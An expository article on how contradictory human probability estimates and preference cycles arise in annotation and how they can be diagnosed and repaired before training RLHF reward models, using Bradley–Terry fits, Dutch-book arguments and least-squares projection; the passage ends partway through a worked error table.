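# Repairing inconsistent human judgments before they are used to train reward models

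## What inconsistent judgments are and how they become training targets

Human judgments are inconsistent when they cannot all be right. A person may prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Or a person may give three probabilities that no consistent set of beliefs could produce. Judgments like these reach AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's opinions of its outputs. Developers first use the opinions to train a separate reward model, which gives each response a score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Because each score is a single number, the scores cannot represent a circular preference. Either somebody removes the contradictions before training, or the fitting procedure smooths them over.

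### From the labelling screen to a score

Labellers usually see a prompt and two responses and choose the better response. Many labelling screens also let them record how much better it is. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a five-point scale, from strong preference for one response through a tie to strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie. Developers usually reduce the answer to a single bit, chosen or rejected, before training, so most of this detail is lost. Ratings of single responses, say from 1 to 5, can end up in the same form. The developer pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one, so 5 against 4 and 5 against 1 produce the same label. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on pairwise labels and keeps the ratings separately.

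What the developer has now is a list of winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such a list into scores. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), it assumes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability of preferring A is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 higher than B's, and 88% when it is 2 higher. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B) equal A's score minus B's. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

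Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one labelled pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. When several people have judged the same pair, the developer can train on how their votes split instead of on the majority vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, uses the fraction of annotators who prefer the first response as the training target. Under Bradley–Terry, a 70% share trains the model towards scoring the first response about 0.85 points higher than the second.

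Stated probabilities become training targets more directly. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) worked on a task in which annotators read a premise and judge whether a second sentence is true. They replaced the usual categories with a probability scale and trained models to predict the number annotators gave. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which 328 people rated likelihoods on a slider from 0 to 100. They saw one item at a time, and each of the 210 items received 25 to 30 ratings. Neither project involved building a reward model for RLHF.

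*Judging with Confidence* (2025) covers AI judges, which are models that assess other models' responses. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a judge on probabilistic labels from 5,000 prompts with ten annotations each. It did better than the untrained model but worse than judges trained on a larger set of binary labels. That is one reason to spend an annotation budget on many pairs with one label each, although labeling each pair only once makes contradictions harder to find.

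Many preference datasets leave little room for contradictions to show. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that annotators typically compare a given response with only one other. If every response appears in a single pair, the labels cannot form a cycle. The reward model can still score every response because it uses the text and generalises from similar cases. At the other extreme, Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two AI models, has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. Ranking screens also hide cycles, because a labeller who must put several responses in order cannot record a cycle, even if their pairwise judgments would have formed one.

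### Probabilities that fit together

Suppose a football match is about to start. Let A be a home win and B a draw, so that A and B cannot both happen. A person says:

- P(A) = 0.5
- P(B) = 0.4
- P(A or B) = 0.6

When two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Here that sum is 0.9, but the person said 0.6.

Hess and Levine (2024) give the general definition in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. The probabilities stated for a list of events are coherent if at least one probability distribution assigns exactly those numbers to those events. The coherent set is the set of all coherent lists of answers. For the football match, it contains every triple (a, b, a + b) in which a and b are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. These triples form a flat triangle inside the cube of all possible answers, and the point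 (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) is not on it.

Any two of the person's three answers are consistent, but all three together are not. The 0.5 and the 0.4 leave a 0.1 chance of a home defeat, the 0.5 and the 0.6 imply a 0.1 chance of a draw, and the 0.4 and the 0.6 imply a 0.2 chance of a home win. Because each pair is possible, we can't tell from arithmetic alone which number is wrong.

This sense of "coherent" comes from Bruno de Finetti, who identified degrees of belief with the prices at which a person would bet. On this view, each probability is the person's fair price, in dollars, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bookmaker sells the person a ticket on A for $0.50 and a ticket on B for $0.40, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from them for $0.60. The person's gains and losses are as follows.

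| Result | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Ticket sold on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win (A) | +0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Draw (B) | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Home defeat | −0.50 | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.30 |

Every trade is fair by the person's own numbers, yet together they cost the person 30 cents whatever happens, which is the gap between 0.9 and 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that prices that break the axioms of probability always permit a sure loss of this kind, and that prices that obey the axioms never do, given suitable limits on the bets. The entry also gives reasons not to put too much weight on the lost money, since a person can refuse to bet, and reversing all three trades would give the person a certain gain of 30 cents. Annotators are not betting, but the sure loss still matters for labelling because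 it proves that no probability distribution fits their answers.

A model trained on each of the three numbers as a separate target can reproduce the contradiction, because the loss has no term that connects the questions. A low error on the training data therefore does not show that the predictions are consistent with each other.

### A ranking is one thing, additive scores another

People tend to conflate three standards when they call labels inconsistent. The first is that probabilities must follow the laws of probability. The second is that preferences must fit a consistent ranking, which requires them to be transitive. This means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) breaks this rule, so no ranking can reproduce it. The third standard, and the strictest for choices, is the Bradley–Terry model, which requires choice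 probabilities to follow from differences between scores.

Transitivity is easy to check when one person answers each question once, but harder when answers vary between days or annotators. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives the example of a student, Jim, whose adviser picks the alumni center over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. These majorities form a cycle, even though each choice follows a consistent ranking, because the adviser teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearer to that day's classroom. Another student, Bob, has an adviser who picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These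 majorities are transitive, but no mixture of rankings could produce the percentages. Even if the first preference fails on 10% of days and the second on a different 10%, both hold on the other 80%, so the alumni center must beat the coffee shop at least that often.

The general form of that argument is the triangle inequality. If every choice follows some ranking, then P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) cannot exceed 1, where P(x, y) is the share of choices in which x beats y. The value is exactly 1 for Jim's adviser and 1.1 for Bob's. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper, recommends giving up the majority test as a model of one person's transitive preferences. A cycle among majority votes in preference data therefore does not prove that any annotator was inconsistent.

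The Bradley–Terry model requires more than either test. Xing (2026) states in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that scores reproducing the choice probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If A beats B in 75% of choices and B beats C in 75%, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Score differences add, so odds multiply, and A must beat C at 9 to 1, or in 90% of choices. If A beats C in only 80%, the ranking is still clear, but no scores reproduce all three probabilities exactly.

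Votes can violate Bradley–Terry even when no annotator has made a mistake. Four annotators judge three responses. Three rank them A, B, C and the fourth ranks them C, B, A. Each annotator is consistent, and the votes on every pair split 75 to 25. The table compares these votes with the two advisers' choices (with A for the alumni center, B for the library and C for the coffee shop) and with a set of votes that does satisfy Bradley–Terry.

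| Choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majorities form a ranking | A mixture of rankings fits | Bradley–Terry scores fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | no | yes | no |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | yes | no | no |
| Four annotators | 75% | 75% | 75% | yes | yes | no |
| Additive votes | 75% | 75% | 90% | yes | yes | yes |

A developer can still fit Bradley–Terry to the four annotators' votes. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A about a 68% chance of beating B, B about 68% against C, and A about 82% against C. None of these matches the annotators' vote shares. Training on inconsistent targets is therefore a kind of repair, even if nobody chose it. Xing shows that when the log-odds are small, the fit is approximately a projection of the observed log-odds onto the closest additive score differences, with more weight on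 the pairs that annotators saw more often.

One person with fixed values can also fail the additivity test. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value times an attention factor, plus any default leaning. If the factor is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores. If some differences are easier to notice than others, the log-odds are generally not additive, even when the majority picks the better response in every pair. Xing also found a cyclic component in human votes from Chatbot Arena that was too large for sampling noise to explain. Those votes pool many people, so they cannot be used to separate the effect of uneven attention from that of differing tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) treats differing annotators and preference cycles as separate violations of Bradley–Terry, and reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot recover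 the mix of preferences in a group.

Answers that fail the additivity test conflict with a modelling choice, so researchers can change the model instead of the answers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one alternative, the General Preference Model, which represents each response by a list of numbers instead of a single score and can reproduce cycles. Changing the model may not always be worth the trouble. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to put responses in the right order, and the Bradley–Terry fit to the four annotators' votes does rank A first, B second and C third, as the majority did.

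### The repairs on offer

Developers already repair preference data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models and their training data, cycles typically appear as clusters of conflicting labels on similar prompts and responses. The developers compare the labels with a trusted reward model and correct or down-weight those that conflict with it. Work on repairing stated probabilities comes mostly from decision research, the study of how people judge and choose. The people studied were usually forecasting or answering general questions, not labelling data for an AI system.

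There are four main courses to take with an inconsistent set of answers:

- Projection replaces all the judgments with the closest consistent ones under a chosen distance, so that 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 might become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7.
- Minimal change alters as few judgments as possible and leaves the rest alone, for instance by raising only the 0.6.
- Discarding removes conflicting judgments, items or annotators and puts nothing in their place.
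- Returning the answers to the person who gave them leaves the correction to that person.

These repairs produce different training targets from the same answers, and making the answers consistent does not make them accurate. If a person was right about the home win and the draw and made a mistake only on the third question, projection changes the two accurate numbers as well. Evaluating a repair therefore requires determining which errors it removes, which it spreads to sound judgments, and what the reward model learns as a result.

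The other open question is whether to intervene earlier, on the labelling screen. After a person has said that P(A) is 0.5, a coherent answer for "A or B" can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Once they add that P(B) is 0.4, the only coherent answer is 0.9. Software could display these limits, called the implied bounds of the earlier answers, while the person works. The person in the example would then probably not have entered 0.6. But if 0.6 was the considered answer and 0.5 the careless one, the display would have led them to replace the considered answer with one that fit the mistake.

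## Where the inconsistency comes from

The person who gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 for the football match may have had a settled view and reported it imprecisely. The wording of the questions may also have changed the answers, or the person may have had no view about the match. The numbers look the same in each case, but the right repair depends on the cause. Averaging several answers, for example, helps only if the person had a belief to report. Preference cycles can have the same three causes, so the right way to repair them also depends on which one produced them.

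### Noise and shrinkage

People can rarely calculate the probability of an everyday event. They may instead recall or imagine a few cases and count. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, use the example of a coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. Someone who wonders about their chances remembers some past throws, pictures some new ones, and notes how many succeed. If only one throw comes to mind and it succeeds, the raw success rate is 100%, which nobody should believe on the strength of one throw. In the model, people correct for this by adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures:

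answer = (count + b) / (N + 2b)

Here N is the number of mental samples and "count" is the number in which the event happens. With b = 1, the single successful throw gives an answer of 2/3 instead of 1. In Bayesian terms, b describes what the person assumes about probabilities in general before drawing any samples, and b = 1 means they assume every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

If the person's underlying probability is p, the count averages N × p, so

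average answer = (N × p + b) / (N + 2b).

The average answer always lies between p and 0.5. Suppose four exclusive events cover all the possibilities, each with probability 0.25, and let N = 10 and b = 1. The average count is 2.5, so the average answer is 3.5/12, or 0.29, and the four answers sum to 1.17 on average. With only two such events, one average answer is too high by as much as the other is too low, so the answers sum to 1 on average. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later version of the model, gives the general rule that the answers for M exclusive parts of an event exceed the answer for the whole event by (M − 1)b/(N + 2b) on average. If the parts cover every possibility, their answers sum to more than 1, by (M − 2)b/(N + 2b) on average.

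The size of the effect depends heavily on b. Zhu and colleagues estimated b to be 0.27, based on how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance". That value would bring the sum for the four events down to 1.05.

Besides this shrinkage, the answers contain random noise. If the person draws ten fresh samples for each of the four questions, a count of 1 gives an answer of 0.17 and a count of 4 gives 0.42. The total averages 1.17 but falls below 1 about 18% of the time. In the football example, if the person's real beliefs were 0.45 for a home win, 0.30 for a draw and 0.75 for either, then with the same N and b the first two answers would exceed the third by 0.08 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A gap of 0.3 is about one standard deviation above that average, so a person with coherent beliefs could easily produce it.

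The same mechanism can make a combination of events look more likely than one of those events alone. Checking two conditions takes more effort than checking one, so in the model people may draw fewer samples when they judge a combination. If a person believes the probability of frost is 0.10 and the probability of frost and ice together is 0.08, ten samples give an average answer of 0.17 for frost, while five give 0.20 for frost and ice.

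Costello and Watts attribute the same errors to faulty memory. In their model, people report the raw share of cases but misread each remembered case with probability d, so the average answer is (1 − 2d)p + d. If d equals b/(N + 2b), the two models predict identical averages for single events. With N = 10 and b = 1, people would misread one case in twelve. The models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, and two experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the first with 59 participants judging the weather, favoured the sampler's predictions of average answers. Both models assume that coherent beliefs lie behind the incoherent answers, which matters more for repairing labels than the differences between them.

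Experimental data support shrinkage. By the laws of probability, P(A) + P(B) equals P(A and B) + P(A or B). Each side has two terms, so shrinkage cancels out, and people's average answers nearly satisfy the equation. When one side has more terms than the other, as in the football example, average answers break the rule in the direction that shrinkage predicts.

The quantity to recover is p, the person's belief, which may itself be wrong about the world. Averaging repeated answers removes the noise but still gives 0.29 where the belief was 0.25. Reversing the formula would remove the remaining difference if the developer knew N and b, which a later section discusses.

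### Parts that outweigh the whole

Shrinkage depends on how many questions there are. Other errors depend on how the questions describe the event. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions and not to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but the longer description generally gets a higher number. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability of A as against B is

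s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out what a description contains, which psychologists call unpacking, increases its support. Suppose a machine has broken down and there are three possible causes, each with a support of 2 when named. A person asked about one cause weighs it against "something else". That phrase covers the other two causes but names neither, so its support is perhaps 3 instead of 4. Each cause then gets a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, and the three probabilities sum to 1.2. If there are only two possible causes, the person weighs one named cause against the other, and the probabilities sum to 1.

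Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them about one of four outcomes. The average answers were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
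| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

They also gave the case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay, and the other half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%.

The sampler also predicts that the judged probabilities of two opposites sum to 1 and those of four outcomes sum to more than 1. But the formula cannot explain the physicians' numbers by itself. With b = 1, a total of 164% requires an N of about 1. At that N, no average answer could be lower than 32%, but the physicians gave 14% to death in hospital.

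David Mandel's 2005 study of terrorism forecasts found an even larger gap. Undergraduates judged the probability of a terrorist attack, of an attack by al-Qaeda, and of an attack by people with no connection to al-Qaeda. The two parts summed to 2.4 times the whole on average. Under the sampler, the average for two parts can be at most double the average for the whole, because the sampler adds 2b to the sum of the parts and b to the whole. Noise could push an average of individual ratios somewhat higher, but unpacking is the more natural explanation.

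Each physician in the Tel Aviv study answered only one question, so the contradiction was between groups that saw different descriptions. The same thing happens when a labelling project splits related questions among annotators.

A further experiment shows that probabilities can sum to 100% and still depend on which options a form names. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain and told them that their probabilities should sum to 100%. Half saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", while the others saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. Doctors with the short list gave 50% to "none of the above". Doctors with the long list gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% from the first group and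 16% from the second. A repair method that only corrects violations of probability theory would leave these answers unchanged.

Unpacking can affect choices too. In another of their experiments, 20% of medical students recommended a head scan for a patient with fever and headache when the description named only sinusitis as a possible cause. When it also named four other conditions, 32% did.

Unpacking an event into typical examples tends to raise its judged probability, and unusual ones can lower it. In the 2023 version of the sampler, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to where the mental search begins. An unusual example starts people off among improbable cases, and each new sample tends to resemble the last. The original sampler draws its samples independently, so it cannot explain an effect of wording alone.

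Wording can also change the number that answers shrink towards. When people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they think of two possibilities, and their answers drift towards 1/2. If the question is instead whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they think of seven possibilities, and their answers drift towards 1/7.

An event has the same probability however someone describes it, and estimates of that probability can sometimes be checked against records. All four Tel Aviv averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. It is less clear that the person has a single belief that every wording distorts. If they don't, averaging over wordings produces a compromise between descriptions, which may be no closer to the truth than the answer to the best-worded question. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities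 at similar levels of detail, and the same advice would suit people who write labelling questions.

### One annotator, several criteria

Preference cycles can arise without noise or misleading wording. Suppose an annotator cares about honesty, helpfulness and brevity, and ranks three responses on each.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A | B | C |
| Helpfulness | B | C | A |
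| Brevity | C | A | B |

An annotator comparing responses A, B and C in pairs might pick A over B because B is less honest, then B over C because the difference in helpfulness stands out, and C over A because the difference in length does. Each choice has a good reason, but together they form a cycle. Picking whichever response wins on more criteria gives the same cycle. If the annotator had instead scored each response on every criterion and added the scores using fixed weights, there would be no cycle.

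Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built cycles like this from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated responses for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction-following. They made four sets of cycles, each using three of these criteria, and trained reward models on them. On comparisons left out of training, Bradley–Terry models were right between 50% and 63% of the time, and the General Preference Model was right every time. The highest accuracy a Bradley–Terry model could reach is 67%, because no set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right. Zhang and colleagues constructed these cycles on purpose, so the experiment shows what each kind of model can learn but not how often real annotators switch criteria.

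Sometimes one word covers several criteria. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data reflect real preferences, that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. Each annotator can apply their own reading consistently, so repeating the question doesn't reveal that their readings differ. A developer might then conclude that the annotators have different values and build a personalised model for each of them, when the project only needed clearer instructions.

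When a judgment involves several criteria, each criterion has a true answer, but the overall judgment has one only once somebody decides how much each criterion counts. The annotator may never have decided this.

### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

With three annotators in place of the three criteria, the table illustrates the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Annotator 1 ranks the responses A, B, C; annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A; and annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B.

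| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2 to 1 |

The majorities form the same cycle as the choices of Jim's adviser, so no reward model can agree with all three. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use a lenient standard, under which a reward model captures a group's preferences if it gives a higher score to the response the majority prefers in every pair, whatever the size of the majority. They prove that, if no vote is tied, such a reward model exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle.

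If there is a cycle, no scores can match the preferences, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If there is no cycle, one response beats all the others. That response gets the highest score, and repeating this step with the remaining responses produces scores that match every preference.

The standard is much weaker than Bradley–Terry. The four annotators in the previous section meet it, although no Bradley–Terry scores match their vote shares. The theorem therefore rules out every scoring method for cyclic majorities, regardless of the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

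Checking for cycles only requires looking at groups of three, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

If three annotators rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce such a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds even when some responses are more likely than others to rank high, as long as the differences in their appeal stay within fixed limits. They conclude that developers should model pairwise preferences directly instead of using scores.

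That conclusion seems too strong to me as a reading of the theorem alone.

A single cycle among dozens of responses is enough to satisfy the condition, and that cycle may involve three responses that people like about equally, where a wrong order does little harm. Because the appeal of responses is bounded, adding more of them also makes near-ties more common. Most preference datasets compare only two responses per prompt.

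Each annotator in Condorcet's example has a true ranking but the group has none, so repairing the labels means deciding whom to overrule. Reversing the majority for A over B leaves the ranking B, C, A, which is annotator 2's. Reversing B over C instead leaves annotator 3's ranking, and reversing C over A leaves annotator 1's. Each repair changes only one label in the dataset, but it gives one person's opinion precedence over the other two.

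### No settled opinion

People may also answer inconsistently because they have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to be answering at random. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Labellers often have to give an answer, so their judgments may include non-attitudes too.

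The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in 1995, which is that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. They may choose A over B and then put a higher number on B, or react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference reflects things the person cares about, but a different question might have brought out different ones.

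Ghafouri and colleagues found likely examples of both in ratings of AI systems. One annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. These cases are extreme, but smaller conflicts were common in both datasets.

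Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 cases in which an annotator had given conflicting ratings to an identical exchange, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures to do the task properly, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions need some caution. The scheme separates non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to prefer one rating to another, so conflicting ratings of a greeting count as non-attitudes almost by definition. Careless clicking could also produce ratings of 10, 50 and 100 for the same exchange. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and wording of the prompt. That is a fair answer for the dataset as a whole, but it doesn't show what caused a particular rating.

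The three ratings of the greeting average 53, but this number doesn't estimate anything if the annotator had no opinion. Constructed preferences are harder to dismiss. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but caution that some of the variation may depend on the phrasing or the order of the responses, which a reward model should not learn.

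### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves different traces, but seeing them usually takes labels that the project would not otherwise collect.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it | What there is to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat the item with the same annotator | Answers scatter around a stable average | The person's belief |
| Shrinkage | Ask about an event and its opposite, then about finer divisions | Two answers sum to 1 on average, four to more | The person's belief, after a correction |
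| Unpacking | Describe the same event to random halves of the annotators in different detail | The average changes with the description | The event's probability, but perhaps no single belief |
| Several criteria | Collect a separate judgment for each criterion | Each criterion gives a ranking, while overall choices cycle | One answer per criterion |
| Pooling | Have single annotators judge every pair | Individuals are consistent, while the majority cycles | Each person's ranking, but no group ranking |
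| Non-attitude | Repeat the item and offer "no opinion" | Answers vary widely, or many people take the option | Nothing |
| Constructed preference | Reword the item or swap the order of responses | Answers shift with the presentation | At most a weak or conditional preference |

Repeating a question once does little to distinguish an annotator with a settled belief from one with no opinion. If a person with a settled belief of 0.5 follows the sampler with N = 10 and b = 1, two of their answers to the same question will differ by a third or more about 12% of the time. The developer therefore needs several repeats, or answers to related questions. A settled belief should also show up in the related answers, whereas non-attitudes don't correlate with related attitudes. Repeats work better after a delay, since an annotator who remembers the first answer may give it again.

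The same labels can be inconsistent for several reasons. The physicians' 164% total could partly reflect shrinkage as well as unpacking, and because each physician answered only one question, the data don't show how much each contributed. Asking every physician about all four outcomes would have shown whether individuals contradicted themselves, but it would also have shown them the alternatives, which might have changed their answers.

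Pooling is the easiest cause to check when the dataset records who gave each label and some annotators judged all three pairs, because the developer can look for cycles within each person's choices without collecting new data. The more widely used preference datasets seldom include repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same people had rated identical or similar items. They suggest adding a small set of repeated items to a labelling project, but say that nobody yet knows how small the set can be and still be useful.

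## Moving probabilities to a coherent set

Suppose a developer wants to keep the belief behind the answers 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 but cannot ask the person again. Many coherent triples could replace these answers, and projection picks the closest one. If the developer measures error as the sum of the squared differences between the answers and the outcome, the repaired answers also have a lower error than the originals, however the match ends.

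### Outcomes as corner points

The match can end in three ways. For each of them, write 1 for every event that happens and 0 for every event that doesn't, in the order home win, draw, home win or draw:

- home win: (1, 0, 1)
- draw: (0, 1, 1)
- home defeat: (0, 0, 0)

Someone who already knew the result would give one of these lists as their answers. Someone who doesn't know it gives each of the three results a probability, and their coherent answers are the average of the three lists, weighted by those probabilities. With 0.4 on a home win, 0.3 on a draw and 0.3 on a defeat, the average is (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the general rule, which goes back to de Finetti, that a list of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the lists for the possible outcomes. Geometrically, the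 coherent set is a polytope with those lists as its corners, which in this example is the flat triangle described earlier.

The shape of the coherent set depends on the questions. Hess and Levine use the probabilities that tomorrow will be warm, that it will be rainy, and that it will be both. Tomorrow has four possible outcomes, so the coherent set is a solid with four corners, (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Each of its four faces corresponds to a rule. P(both) cannot be less than 0, greater than P(warm) or greater than P(rainy), and P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(both) cannot exceed 1.

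A mistake is more likely to break a rule when the coherent set is flat than when it is solid. In the football example, the first two answers fix the third, so almost any slip moves the answers off the triangle. In the weather example, answers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 are well inside the solid. Any one of them could be wrong by 0.1 without breaking a rule, so projection would not correct the mistake.

### Projection as a least-squares problem

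Call the repaired answers x, y and z. Projection under ordinary squared distance is the problem

minimise (x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.4)² + (z − 0.6)²

subject to z = x + y, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1.

The shortest path from a point to a flat surface meets the surface at a right angle. For the surface z = x + y, that means lowering the first two answers and raising the third, all by the same amount t. The first two answers sum to 0.9 and the third is 0.6, an excess of 0.3. This adjustment reduces the excess by 3t, so t = 0.1 removes it and the repaired answers are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7.

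The same reasoning works for any number of mutually exclusive events and their union. Each answer moves by the excess divided by the number of answers. Four events and their union give five answers, so an excess of 0.3 would move each answer by 0.06.

Splitting the excess equally can push an answer below 0, which the inequalities rule out. If the person had said 0.05, 0.9 and 0.5, the excess would be 0.45 and equal shares would make the home win −0.10. The closest coherent answers are instead 0, 0.7 and 0.7. A developer who uses squared distance should check for zeros like this one, because a model trained on them learns that an event is impossible when the annotator only thought it unlikely.

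The least-squares approach also has a statistical justification. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares the problem to a surveyor's. Measured angles and distances never quite agree with geometry, so the surveyor finds the geometrically possible positions that fit the measurements best. On this view, the person has coherent probabilities, and each stated answer is one of them plus an error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and nothing else is known about the true values, the least-squares answers are the most probable ones.

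Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended the idea to groups whose members can choose which events to judge. Their Coherent Approximation Principle replaces all the probabilities a panel has given with the coherent set that minimizes the sum of squared changes. If every member is coherent and judges the same events, the result is the simple average. If members judge different events, averaging can produce incoherent probabilities even when every member is coherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, with two events, p and q, and a blank wherever a judge abstained.

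| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Closest coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| p and q | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each judge's probabilities are coherent, but the averages make "p and q" twice as likely as q. The last column shows the result of applying the principle to these averages. The average for p stays the same because only the other two conflict, and those two both move to their midpoint.

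### Why the total error falls

After the match, each answer can be compared with what happened. The table gives the squared errors for the home win, the draw and "home win or draw", in that order.

| Result | Original answers (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) | Repaired answers (0.4, 0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.57 | 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54 |
| Draw | 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.77 | 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.74 |
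| Home defeat | 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.77 | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.74 |

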